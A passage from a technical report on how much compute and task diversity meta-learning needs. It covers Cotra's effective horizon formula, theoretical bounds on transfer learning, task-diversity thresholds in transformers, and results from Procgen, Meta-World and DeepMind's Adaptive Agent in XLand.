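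Training from scratch is also a weak baseline. Suppose an ordinary network takes $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to pretrain and then $10^5$ fine-tuning steps, or $6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, per task. Meta-training uses $5.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP more than pretraining and saves just under $6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per task, so it takes about 90,000 tasks to use less total compute than transfer learning, rather than the 1,000 needed to beat training from scratch.

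Fast adaptation can also save time. A robot that takes ten steps a second needs under two minutes for 1,000 steps and more than 11 days for $10^7$. For such a robot, fast adaptation may be worthwhile even if it never saves any FLOP.

### Effective horizon length

The number of steps before training gets a useful signal also matters outside meta-learning. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) calls the general version of this quantity the effective horizon length. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes it in a summary of Cotra's draft report as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets a signal at every word, while a model trained to learn new games quickly gets one only after it has had time to learn a game.

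Cotra estimates training compute as

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

- $F$ is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is about three or four words.
- $H$ is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
- $P$ is the number of parameters.
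- $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants that describe how data requirements grow with model size, so $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of effective horizons the model needs.

One of her examples is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes $H = 3{,}600$, or one subjective hour, along with $F = 10^{11}$, $P = 3 \times 10^9$, $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. The model then needs about $6.5 \times 10^{10}$ hours of play, and the total is about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million in 2020. (The formula as printed in her report has $10^{11}$ in place of $P$, which would give about $4 \times 10^{26}$, but her total matches $3 \times 10^9$ parameters.)

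In a meta-learning problem, $F \times H$ corresponds to the compute for one lifetime and $K P^{\alpha}$ to the number of lifetimes. With Cotra's constants, a model of $10^8$ parameters would need about $4 \times 10^9$ lifetimes, about 400 times as many as in the illustration above. The formula also links factors that the illustration treated as independent. Tripling $P$ raises the number of lifetimes by a factor of $3^{0.8} \approx 2.4$, and if $F$ also triples, total compute rises about sevenfold.

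The formula has no symbol for the number or variety of tasks, so width can affect the result only indirectly, for example by requiring a larger model or a longer horizon, or by changing $K$. The formula therefore doesn't determine how steeply training compute rises with width, although Cotra's forecasts for human-like learning depend heavily on the value of $H$.

Choosing $H$ is especially hard when a problem mixes skills with short and long horizons. Cotra considers a model in which a fraction $q$ of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on, for horizons from one second to about 32 years. With $q = 0.2$ the average horizon is 4.4 years, and with $q = 0.8$ it is 15 minutes. Compute is proportional to $H$, so lowering $q$ from 0.8 to 0.2 multiplies the compute estimate by about 150,000.

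Some evidence suggests that the average horizon can be much shorter than the task. Cotra notes that OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although she puts a typical game at about 20 minutes. She attributes its strong play to excellent fast combat, which made up for weaker long-term strategy.

### Hilton and colleagues' test

Cotra's formula makes data requirements proportional to the horizon. Hilton and colleagues tested this relationship in a larger study of how performance depends on model size and experience. They trained networks of many sizes on three games from Procgen (a benchmark that generates game levels automatically), on a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and on a toy problem based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

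Game scores are awkward for this purpose because they don't rise smoothly with skill. In the Procgen shooter StarPilot, going from 10 points to 15 takes little extra ability. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured an agent by its intrinsic performance $I$, the least compute that any of their model sizes needed to reach the same score. In a simplified notation, it approximately followed

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{r}} + \frac{b}{E^{s}}.$$

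$N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of interactions between the agent and its environment, and $a$, $b$, $r$, $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted to the results. The first term is the penalty for a small model and the second for limited experience.

The toy problem isolated the effect of the horizon. At each step the agent labelled a random digit and immediately received a reward of one if it was right and zero if it was wrong. Hilton and colleagues then varied the horizon $h$ from 1 to 256 by changing how far ahead the algorithm looked for rewards when assigning credit. At $h = 1$ each guess got credit only for its own reward, while at $h = 256$ it also got credit for rewards on later digits. The guess could not have affected those later rewards, so the longer horizon only added noise.

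In theory, the variance of the gradient in this problem is approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right).$$

$\Sigma$ is the noise inherent in the task, and $\Pi$ is the noise from poor credit assignment, which adds nothing when $h = 1$. Apart from the small $1/h$ term, the formula is a constant plus an amount proportional to $h$. The number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and large models. At very short horizons, the number fell slightly as $h$ rose, which Hilton and colleagues suspect was caused by a problem with the training settings.

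The constant term strongly affects how much the total grows with $h$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task needs one million steps plus 10,000 for each unit of $h$. Raising $h$ from 1 to 10 increases the total by about 9%, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by about nine. Cotra's proportional rule is a good approximation only in the second case. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the constant term becomes negligible in any realistic set of tasks.

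Across all the environments, the best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between about 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes earlier results for models of text and images. The coefficient varied far more. To use compute efficiently, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits with $h = 1$. Dota 2's longer horizon is a plausible cause, but the two problems differ in many other ways.

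Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on their exact exponents. They did not do a separate training run, with its own learning-rate schedule, for each compute budget, and the larger models were undertrained at long horizons. The toy problem leaves out exploration, because no action affects what the agent sees next, and the difficulty of finding rare rewards. The experiments also did not compare training on families of different widths.

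### Later evidence on long horizons

Later work has mostly cited this result instead of replicating it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls for scaling laws for horizon length in agents, and *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites Hilton and colleagues' finding to support its premise that the number of interactions should adapt to an agent's ability. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by an Epoch AI researcher, concludes that the theoretical evidence weakly supports the hypothesis and that the measurements are inconclusive. It argues that the horizon of a real task is too hard to measure for reliable forecasts, and that applying the formula directly would overestimate the compute needed when most training can happen on shorter tasks. For example, feedback on running a company can take months or years, but a person learns many of the necessary skills from much faster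 feedback.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) tested how longer horizons affect language-model agents by training them to use websites with a limit of either 5 or 20 interactions per attempt. Agents limited to 5 learned quickly, then overfitted and got worse. With a limit of 20, noisy credit assignment slowed learning, but the agents eventually behaved more robustly. They did better than the short-horizon agents in a complex content-management system that required exploration, though the difference was minimal on a simpler Reddit-style site. The paper's solution is to lengthen the attempts as training proceeds.

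Long attempts may not always need long training, because a small improvement in per-step reliability can greatly increase the number of steps an agent completes without a mistake. If errors were independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right would have an even chance of completing 693. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that a model's past errors make further mistakes more likely, so the gain could be smaller or larger than this calculation suggests.

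*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides more direct evidence from Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Training became more stable and performance improved when agents could use actions that bundled several steps together, or when the experimenters split the goal into subgoals. Agents trained on shorter tasks could also often handle longer, harder ones without further training. The longer tasks were versions of familiar problems, so the result suggests a way to reduce $T$ within a family. It doesn't show whether this would also work when a wider family adds new kinds of task.

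## How many training tasks are needed, in theory and in small experiments

When tasks have something in common, a learner can work it out once and reuse it on every new task. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, credit Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) with the first general bounds on the error of such a learner. Baxter assumed that the tasks are drawn at random and all depend on the same features of the input.

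In the version that Tripuraneni and colleagues prove, the correct answer for task $j$ is $f_j(h(x))$, apart from noise. The function $h$ turns the input $x$ into features, such as the shape of an animal's ears, and is the same for every task. The function $f_j$ turns those features into an answer and belongs to task $j$ alone. Let $C(\mathcal{H})$ be the complexity of the set of functions that $h$ could be, and $C(\mathcal{F})$ the same for $f_j$. As a rough picture, these are the numbers of parameters in the two parts of a network. Learning the features from $t$ tasks takes a total number of examples that scales as $C(\mathcal{H}) + tC(\mathcal{F})$, so each task has to supply about

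$$n \approx C(\mathcal{F}) + \frac{C(\mathcal{H})}{t}.$$

Examples from all tasks carry information about $h$, so the examples needed to learn it can be divided among the tasks. Only task $j$'s own examples carry information about $f_j$, so the number needed to learn $f_j$ doesn't depend on how many tasks there are.

Suppose the features take 10,000 parameters and each task adds 10. The table leaves out constants, which depend on the accuracy required.

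| Training tasks | Examples per task | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

In this example, training on a hundred tasks takes only 10% more data than training on one. For a network of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of examples processed, so extra tasks add little compute until there are several hundred of them. Once the network has good features, a new task needs about 10 examples, compared with about 10,000 for a learner starting from scratch.

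### Tasks that cover the features

These savings depend on the training tasks using all the features. If ears alone were enough to solve every training task, the network would have no reason to learn about muzzles, however many tasks it trained on. Tripuraneni and colleagues express this with a number $\nu$, which measures how well the training tasks cover the space of features. Their bound on the error on a new task, over and above that of the best possible predictor, is of order

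$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + tC(\mathcal{F})}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the number of examples from the new task. The first term comes from imperfect features, and the second from learning the new task on top of them. If $\nu$ halves, each training task needs four times as many examples to keep the first term the same.

An earlier analysis by Andreas Maurer and colleagues (2016) gave a more pessimistic bound. Its first term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and does not depend on $n$, so according to this bound, the only way to improve the features is to add tasks. In practice, however, people often transfer successfully from a few tasks with a lot of data each. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the tasks are diverse instead of relying on a random draw to make them so, and under this assumption all $nt$ examples help in learning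 the features. If each task is a weighted sum of ten features, ten tasks can be enough when their weights point in sufficiently different directions, while a thousand tasks with almost the same weights might not be.

The proof also requires that the inputs have the same distribution in every task, that the set of functions the learner searches include the true ones, and that the new task use the same $h$ as the old tasks.

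### A bound for transformers

Magen and Vardi (2025) prove a related result for in-context learning in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*. Each task is to tell apart two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a vector of length $R$. This vector changes from task to task but always lies in the same $k$-dimensional subspace, which the learner has to discover. With $d = 3$ and $k = 2$, for example, every $\mu$ lies in the same plane.

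The model is a simplified transformer. It multiplies each example in the prompt by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and averages the results to get a rough estimate $\hat{\mu}$ of the centre. It then labels a new point $x$ by the sign of $\hat{\mu}^{\top} W x$. Training adjusts only the matrix $W$. According to the analysis, with enough tasks, $W$ comes to resemble a projection onto the shared subspace, which removes the noise in the other dimensions.

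Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, $dk/R^2$ training tasks are enough. The transformer then needs about $k/R^4$ labelled examples of a new task, whereas any learner without pretraining needs at least about $d/R^4$. Even a learner given the subspace in advance could not do much better than the transformer.

With $d = 500$, $k = 30$ and $R = 2$, the formula gives 3,750 tasks, and doubling $d$ while holding $R$ fixed raises this to 7,500. Magen and Vardi describe the requirement as independent of $d$ because they express it through the signal-to-noise ratio, $\text{SNR} = R/\sqrt{d}$, which turns $dk/R^2$ into $k/\text{SNR}^2$. If the 500 extra dimensions contain only noise, $R$ stays at 2 and the learner needs twice as many tasks. If they also strengthen the signal, so that $R$ rises to about 2.8, then 3,750 tasks are still enough.

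At fixed $R$, compute rises faster than the number of tasks because the theorem also assumes about $d/R^2$ examples per task. Doubling $d$ therefore quadruples the total number of training examples and makes each one twice as long. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Magen and Vardi leave the true minimum open. Their guarantee weakens gradually below $dk/R^2$ tasks. With a quarter as many, the exponent in the error bound roughly halves.

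Like the bounds of Baxter and of Tripuraneni and colleagues, this bound assumes that new tasks share the structure of the old ones. Suppose a new task's $\mu$ is orthogonal to the shared subspace. If $W$ is exactly a projection onto that subspace, it removes the signal, and the transformer's accuracy will be about 50% however many examples the prompt contains. A learner with no pretraining would succeed after about $d/R^4$ examples, so pretraining that was close to optimal for the family would do harm on this task.

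### The task-diversity threshold

A bound gives a sufficient number of tasks, but a real network may need fewer, or training may fail to find the shared structure at all. Raventós and colleagues directly measured how many tasks networks needed in their eight-slope regression problem by comparing each network with the memoriser and with ridge regression, the general estimator.

They trained an eight-layer transformer on a fixed set of $M$ tasks and repeated this for many values of $M$. Each standard run used 500,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all, so a run with more tasks used the same compute but had fewer sequences per task.

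With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more, it behaved less like the memoriser and more like ridge regression, and by 32,768 tasks ($2^{15}$) it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

Since this improvement was smooth, Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold in another way. They kept each set of tasks fixed and doubled, then quadrupled, the number of sequences in each batch. In runs with up to 16,384 tasks ($2^{14}$), the extra data pushed the network towards memorising the tasks, as one would expect. From 32,768 tasks on, it instead brought the network's predictions closer to ridge regression. The task-diversity threshold, the number of tasks at which the effect of more data reverses, therefore lies between these two values.

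The memoriser still has the lower training loss above the threshold, so perhaps the networks had not trained for long enough to find it. To check, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller, four-layer transformer for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below the threshold, the network came closest to ridge regression early in training and then drifted towards the memoriser, much like the kernel machines that Turnbull and Simon studied. The step at which this drift began grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. With more than about 1,000 tasks, the trend predicted that the drift would begin before 2 million steps, but it had not begun by then. Although a longer run might still show it, slow training alone seems an unlikely explanation.

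Another possibility is that the network memorises its tasks imprecisely, and this imprecision happens to help with new ones. Raventós and colleagues built a memoriser that blurs each stored task by the best possible amount, but the transformer still outperformed it.

Kirsch and colleagues had earlier found, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), that in-context learning emerges on a toy classification problem as the number of training tasks grows. Linear regression has the advantage that researchers can calculate the ideal memoriser and the ideal general learner exactly. Without that comparison, a network might look like a general learner only because it had stored so many tasks that every new one was close to one of them.

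### What moves the threshold

The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of slopes. A grid with just four values for each slope contains $4^8 = 65{,}536$ tasks for eight slopes and $4^{32} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 32. If a network had to train on something close to every task, its threshold would grow at a similar rate.

The number of tasks needed grew far more slowly. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ (about 66,000) tasks for 8, 16 and 32 slopes, so doubling the number of slopes about doubled the number of tasks. This is strong evidence that a very large family can be learned from relatively few tasks when one rule covers all of it. However, the trend rests on only three points, each measured to within a factor of about two. Compute also rose faster than the number of tasks, because the prompts grew from 16 examples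 to 64.

The threshold also depends on the network and how it is trained. Making the four-layer transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorise more tasks. Widening the eight-layer one made no difference. A larger network may therefore need more distinct tasks before it stops memorising, as well as more compute per step. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but worsened performance.

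Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, give a more encouraging answer for a simpler model. They prove that a transformer reduced to a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of independent training tasks to nearly match the best possible ridge regression on new tasks. Such a model probably has too little capacity to behave like the memoriser, so it has no good alternative to the general solution. That would fit the finding that smaller transformers have lower thresholds, but the proof may then not extend to models large enough to memorise.

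Raventós and colleagues drew both the training tasks and the new tasks from the same bell-shaped distribution of slopes. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead varied how widely the training tasks were spread. With a narrow spread, transformers learned new linear functions in context only if those functions came from the training distribution. As the spread increased, the transformers switched to a solution that worked across the whole space of linear functions, including parts they had not trained on. Similar transitions occurred in nonlinear regression.

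Goddard and colleagues map how the number of training tasks and their spread interact. A network trained on enough tasks to stop memorising them can still fail outside a narrow region of the task space, but if the training tasks are spread widely enough, it can handle the rest of the space without training on it. In Bencomo and colleagues' experiments with remainders, by contrast, training on divisors up to 20 did not help networks with larger ones.

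### Several kinds of task at once

With more slopes, or more widely spread slopes, the network still has only one kind of rule to learn. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found that adding new kinds of rule reduced the compute needed for training, even though the network then had more to learn.

When a transformer trains from scratch on a problem such as linear regression in context, its loss often stays flat for thousands of steps and then drops suddenly. Kim and colleagues measured the length of this plateau for four kinds of regression task and two kinds of sparse parity task. In a sparse parity task, each input is a list of ten values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of two or three of them, which the network has to identify from the examples. They trained on every combination of the six kinds and kept the total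 batch size constant, so a step took about the same compute however many kinds it included. The table gives the average number of steps before the loss dropped.

| Kind of task | Alone | With one other kind | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two values | Over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 2,300 |
| Parity of three values | Over 1,000,000 | 60,300 | 3,200 |
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 13,800 | 1,900 |
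| Sparse linear regression | 33,800 | 17,500 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 9,900 | 2,400 |
| Leaky ReLU regression | 9,700 | 3,700 | 1,900 |

When trained on all six kinds together, the network learned every one within about 5,000 steps, while even the quickest kind took 10,700 steps to learn on its own. Linear regression made up only a sixth of the mixed batches, so the network learned it from about a hundredth of the linear-regression data it needed when trained on that kind alone.

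Kim and colleagues show that during the plateau, the network has already learned to recognise which kind of task the prompt contains, but then gives the best answer it can without using the examples any further. This gets it to about 55% accuracy on the parity of two values. It still lacks a general way to work out from the examples which particular function produced them.

Kim and colleagues argue that the different kinds of task share this missing piece and that a network finds it more easily when it appears in several settings. To test whether the tasks share it, they trained a network on one kind of task until it began to leave the plateau, then switched it to another kind, and the second plateau was shorter. They also reproduced the effect of mixed training in a simple two-layer network with no in-context learning, where several outputs depended on the same hidden features. They have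 not identified the shared piece. One candidate was the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it, but pretraining on a task that requires exactly this mechanism did not shorten the plateaus much.

The speed-up also appeared in two architectures other than the transformer, with uneven mixtures, and on simple language tasks. Kim and colleagues still call it only a general tendency and give one exception. Regbench, a set of tasks in which random automata generate the data, shortened the plateaus of other kinds of task, but those tasks did not shorten Regbench's plateaus.

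How much compute this would save in a larger system depends on how much of its training is spent on the plateau. In these problems, the network finishes learning soon after the loss drops, so shortening the plateau can save nearly all of the compute. If a system leaves its plateau after 1% of training and improves slowly from then on, removing the plateau saves only 1%. Kim and colleagues expect that tasks with a more complex, layered structure may have several plateaus, so the saving could recur.

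### More tasks or more training

In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, adding tasks helped a great deal without extra compute, because it stopped the network from memorising. Once memorising is no longer the main problem, adding tasks may help little on its own.

Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, trained networks to do statistical estimation. Each task is a simulated data set together with the parameters that generated it, and the network has to recover the parameters from the data. The standard alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. Li and Yang divided the average squared distance between the network's estimates and the maximum-likelihood estimates by the average squared error of maximum likelihood.

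Going from 50,000 to 200,000 tasks lowered this ratio only from 0.36 to 0.34 when the number of training steps stayed the same, but lowered it to 0.14 when the number of steps grew with the number of tasks. Most of the benefit of the larger set therefore appeared only with more compute. These figures don't fully separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more training, because they don't include a result for 50,000 tasks with the longer training. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a network that departs from maximum likelihood can be more accurate than it on small data sets.

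The number of training tasks a network needs can depend on its design. A generic network that reads a whole data set as one long list may need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with the number of observations, $n$. Li and Yang use a network that ignores the order of the observations. It applies the same small encoder to each one, averages the results, and refines its estimate over several passes. They prove that for this design the number of tasks need only grow polynomially with $n$, and almost linearly when the statistical model is smooth enough. This network needs fewer tasks because its design builds in something already known about them.

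Bounds like this can be far above the number of tasks people use in practice. To match maximum likelihood almost exactly, the theory requires more tasks than $n$ times the number of parameters. For $n = 1{,}000$ observations and a network of 49,293 parameters, that is about 50 million tasks. Li and Yang trained on 50,000 tasks in an application of that size.

### More data per task

Researchers can also leave the number of tasks nearly constant and collect more data on each. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, prove a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with scale, for this case. Their method looks for features that make the training tasks simple. For each candidate set of features, it estimates how complex a predictor each task would need on top of them, and it picks the set whose worst case is least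 complex. With $m$ examples from each training task and $n$ from the new one, the error above the best possible is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right)^{-\beta^{*} + O(1/(\ln m)^{\gamma})}.$$

Here $\beta^{*}$ is the rate at which the error would fall with $n$ if the system had the best features, and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. More training data per task brings the exponent closer to $\beta^{*}$, so the system learns new tasks faster.

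The error falls slowly as the number of examples per training task, $m$, grows. As an invented example, let $\beta^{*} = 0.8$, let the correction be exactly $1/\ln m$, and suppose the new task has 1,000 examples. The error is then about 0.038 with $m = 1{,}000$ and about 0.027 with $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, while the ideal features would give 0.019. Halving the correction requires squaring $m$. The number of tasks has to exceed only a power of $\ln m$. If that power were two, this minimum would rise from 48 to 191 in the example, while the total number of training examples rose 4,000-fold. Under the theorem, a system can therefore learn good features from few tasks, but it needs a lot of data for each one.

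The law also rests on strong assumptions. One set of features must work well for every task in the family. The source of training tasks must give every task a fair chance of having a close match, judged by how quickly the system could learn it. This rules out very rare and unusual tasks. The set of candidate features must also satisfy two limits on its complexity at once, and Fukuchi and colleagues call constructing a concrete example of such a set an important open problem. Until that is done, it is unclear which real networks the law describes. A simpler version of the idea, adding a penalty on complexity to existing meta-learning methods, did help them learn new tasks from fewer examples.

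### Families whose structure is unknown

Applying any of these results to a new task family requires a number that describes the family's hidden structure, such as the dimension $k$ of the shared subspace, the coverage $\nu$, or the exponent $\beta^{*}$. Researchers choose this structure themselves in regression on simulated data, but nobody knows the corresponding values for web text or a collection of video games.

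It might be possible to estimate the directions that tasks depend on from the training tasks, but the estimate can miss directions that matter only for rare or unfamiliar tasks. Suppose nearly all tasks from a source fit a 30-dimensional subspace, but one in 10,000 depends on a 31st direction. A training set of 1,000 tasks from that source has about a 90% chance of containing no such task, in which case the data would not reveal the missing direction. The estimate provides no guarantee for tasks from a different source.

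The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for linear regression also depends on the model. With the same eight slopes, it was about eight times as high for the eight-layer transformer as for the four-layer one. The threshold is also a number of tasks, and there is no agreed way to count the tasks in web text. The favourable results are hard to generalise too. Training on several kinds of task together helps when they share the right structure, but Kim and colleagues could not identify that structure, so we cannot tell in advance whether a new kind of task will behave like quadratic regression or like Regbench.

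The test that Raventós and colleagues used to find their threshold may apply more widely than the threshold itself. Engineers could keep the set of training tasks fixed, add more data about those tasks, and check whether performance on held-out tasks improves or gets worse. If it gets worse, the network is probably memorising and needs more tasks. The test requires no knowledge of the tasks' shared structure, but it works only on a family that somebody has already built and trained on, so it does not predict how many tasks a wider family would need.

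## Results in games and simulated worlds

Researchers can use a program to generate any number of game levels or simulated worlds and hold some out for testing, so they have used them to study much wider task families than linear regression. The earliest families were narrow, such as the slot machines and mazes of RL², which Hoppmann and Scholz call the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners. The test tasks came from the same generators as the training tasks, so RL²'s good results give no evidence about other kinds of task.

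### Game levels

Procgen, the benchmark that includes StarPilot, has 16 games. Karl Cobbe and colleagues, who released it in 2019, trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new ones. The number of training steps did not depend on the size of the set, so larger sets used no more training compute. Agents that trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels in some games. In many games, agents that trained on more levels also ended up with higher scores on the training levels themselves.

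These agents were not meta-learners, because each had to play a new level well on the first attempt. The task family was also narrow in that an agent trained on 10,000 levels of StarPilot had still trained on only one set of rules.

### Robot arms

Meta-World has more kinds of task but far fewer tasks. Its 50 tasks are for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. In its hardest test of meta-learning, a system trains on 45 of them and then has to learn the other five from a few attempts. When Tianhe Yu and colleagues released the benchmark in 2019, the methods they tried struggled even on the 45 training tasks, so the poor results on the other five didn't show whether 45 tasks were too few.

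Progress since then is hard to measure because the benchmark kept changing. In *Meta-World+*, Reginald McLean and colleagues (2025) found many undocumented changes that prevent fair comparisons between published results. They released a version of the benchmark that can reproduce the older results.

More recent systems can learn the training tasks. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on the 45 Meta-World tasks and 42 others, which included running robots, robot hands and simulated industrial machines. For each task, they mixed a working controller's actions with random noise and gradually reduced the noise, so that the record looked like an agent learning the task. The transformer learned to predict the next action from everything earlier in the record. When it started a training task with an empty memory, it performed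 poorly at first but improved over successive episodes until it nearly matched the original controller.

It also handled moderate changes to familiar tasks. When Polubarov and colleagues altered gravity and viscosity for the running robots, it still performed nearly as well as the controllers, though it took more episodes. It did slightly worse on industrial tasks with a main setting between 80 and 100, after training on settings from 0 to 75. But it could not yet handle significantly new tasks, such as Meta-World's held-out tasks, despite some successes.

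A network that had only learned to recognise 87 tasks and imitate the right controller for each would produce much the same results. It would perform poorly in early episodes, before it had identified the task, and it would have no controller to imitate on a new task. The improvement on training tasks is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned how to learn.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar limit for simulated bodies such as a cheetah and a walker. Agents did nearly as well on new tasks as on familiar ones when the new tasks fell between those in training, for example when the target speed was between speeds used in training. The gap grew when new tasks went beyond the training range, and entirely new environments were difficult for every method tested.

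Training on many robot tasks can take little compute when the aim is only to perform those tasks well. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained one network on 20 tasks for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. It needed half as much experience as the best single-task learners and one-fortieth as many gradient updates. Each update used a batch four times as large, so the network processed about a tenth as much data. The reduction in FLOP also depends on the sizes of the networks.

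When Nauman and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on several tasks at once without modifying it, it performed worse. They fixed this with a much larger network for estimating future reward, a loss that is less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, and a learned label for each task. The weight updates for different tasks also conflicted less often as the network grew.

The pretrained network also learned new tasks from less experience than one trained from scratch, and this advantage grew with the number of pretraining tasks. However, it learned each new task through further training rather than by using its memory to adapt within a few episodes.

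### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, applied the RL² approach to a far wider family of tasks, XLand 2.0. An earlier memory-based agent with a small transformer had done only marginally better than a random heuristic in Alchemy, a benchmark whose rules inspired part of XLand 2.0.

In one XLand task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right two objects come together. Another destroys the objects needed to make it. The player has to experiment to learn which pair does what, while crossing a landscape with one-way drops.

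A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps for the agent. As in RL², the agent's memory carries over from one trial to the next. During training, an inner lifetime contained one to six trials, or at most 1,800 steps.

The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. It began by partly imitating a smaller agent that had trained for 25 billion steps. The two runs together took about five weeks on 64 Google TPUv3 chips, and the larger agent was still improving when training stopped.

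The team tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with new layouts and new combinations of goals and rules. It improved on over 80% of the tasks when given more trials. On its first trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single-trial lifetimes, so learning to adapt had not harmed its initial performance.

The Adaptive Agents Team estimated the FLOP per step for each network size. Multiplying this figure by the number of steps gives the approximate compute for the main run.

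| Part of training | FLOP per step | Steps | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | $1.76 \times 10^{10}$ | $10^{11}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Updating the network | $3.2 \times 10^{9}$ | $10^{11}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Training the smaller agent | $4.0 \times 10^{9}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Total | | | $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ |

This figure excludes the compute for running the simulator and trying out candidate tasks, but it is still ten times the $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP that the formula $6N \times T \times M$ gives. Most of the difference comes from choosing actions, which took over five times as much compute as updating the network. The team suspects that its software handled single-step queries inefficiently, so a better implementation might have needed much less compute.

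The run also provides a rough check on Cotra's formula. With lifetimes of 75 to 1,800 steps, 100 billion steps make between 56 million and 1.3 billion lifetimes. Her constants give about 12 billion lifetimes for a network of this size, or between 9 and 210 times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent had not finished improving and could get many rewards in one lifetime, while the formula assumes one useful signal per horizon.

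### Automatic curricula

Most tasks drawn at random from XLand are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn much from. The team compared uniform sampling with two automatic curricula.

No-op filtering runs each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that does nothing. It accepts a task for training if the do-nothing player fails it, the agent does not already do well, and the agent's scores vary enough. Prioritised level replay (PLR) needs only one evaluation per candidate. It keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks on which the agent is worst at predicting its own future reward. A fifth of the time, it picks a task from the archive for training. Otherwise it evaluates a new task, which replaces the archived task with the smallest prediction error if the agent's error on the new task is larger. PLR counts only errors in the last trial, because errors in earlier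 trials may just mean that the agent is still exploring.

No-op filtering and PLR both easily beat uniform sampling at the same number of steps and at the same number of FLOP. When compared by FLOP, no-op filtering was slightly ahead early on, but PLR later overtook it. Both methods selected simple tasks first and tasks with more rules later, although nobody had programmed that order.

The comparison shows that the compute needed to train on a wide family of tasks depends heavily on how engineers choose the tasks, so an estimate that assumes uniform sampling could be much too high. The results are learning curves, and they don't give a single figure for the extra compute that uniform sampling would need. To measure it, the team would have had to continue the uniform run until it caught up, if it ever did.

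### Larger pools and more varied worlds

To test the effect of the number of tasks, the team trained agents on two pools. The smaller combined 4,000 layouts with 50,000 games, for 200 million tasks. The larger combined 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games, for 25 billion tasks. On each pool, the team trained agents with 76 million and 175 million parameters for 25 billion steps each.

Both agents did better on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the larger agent gained more. The improvement was clearest at the 20th percentile of scores, which reflects performance on tasks the agents did poorly on. Since the number of training steps did not change, the extra tasks required almost no extra compute.

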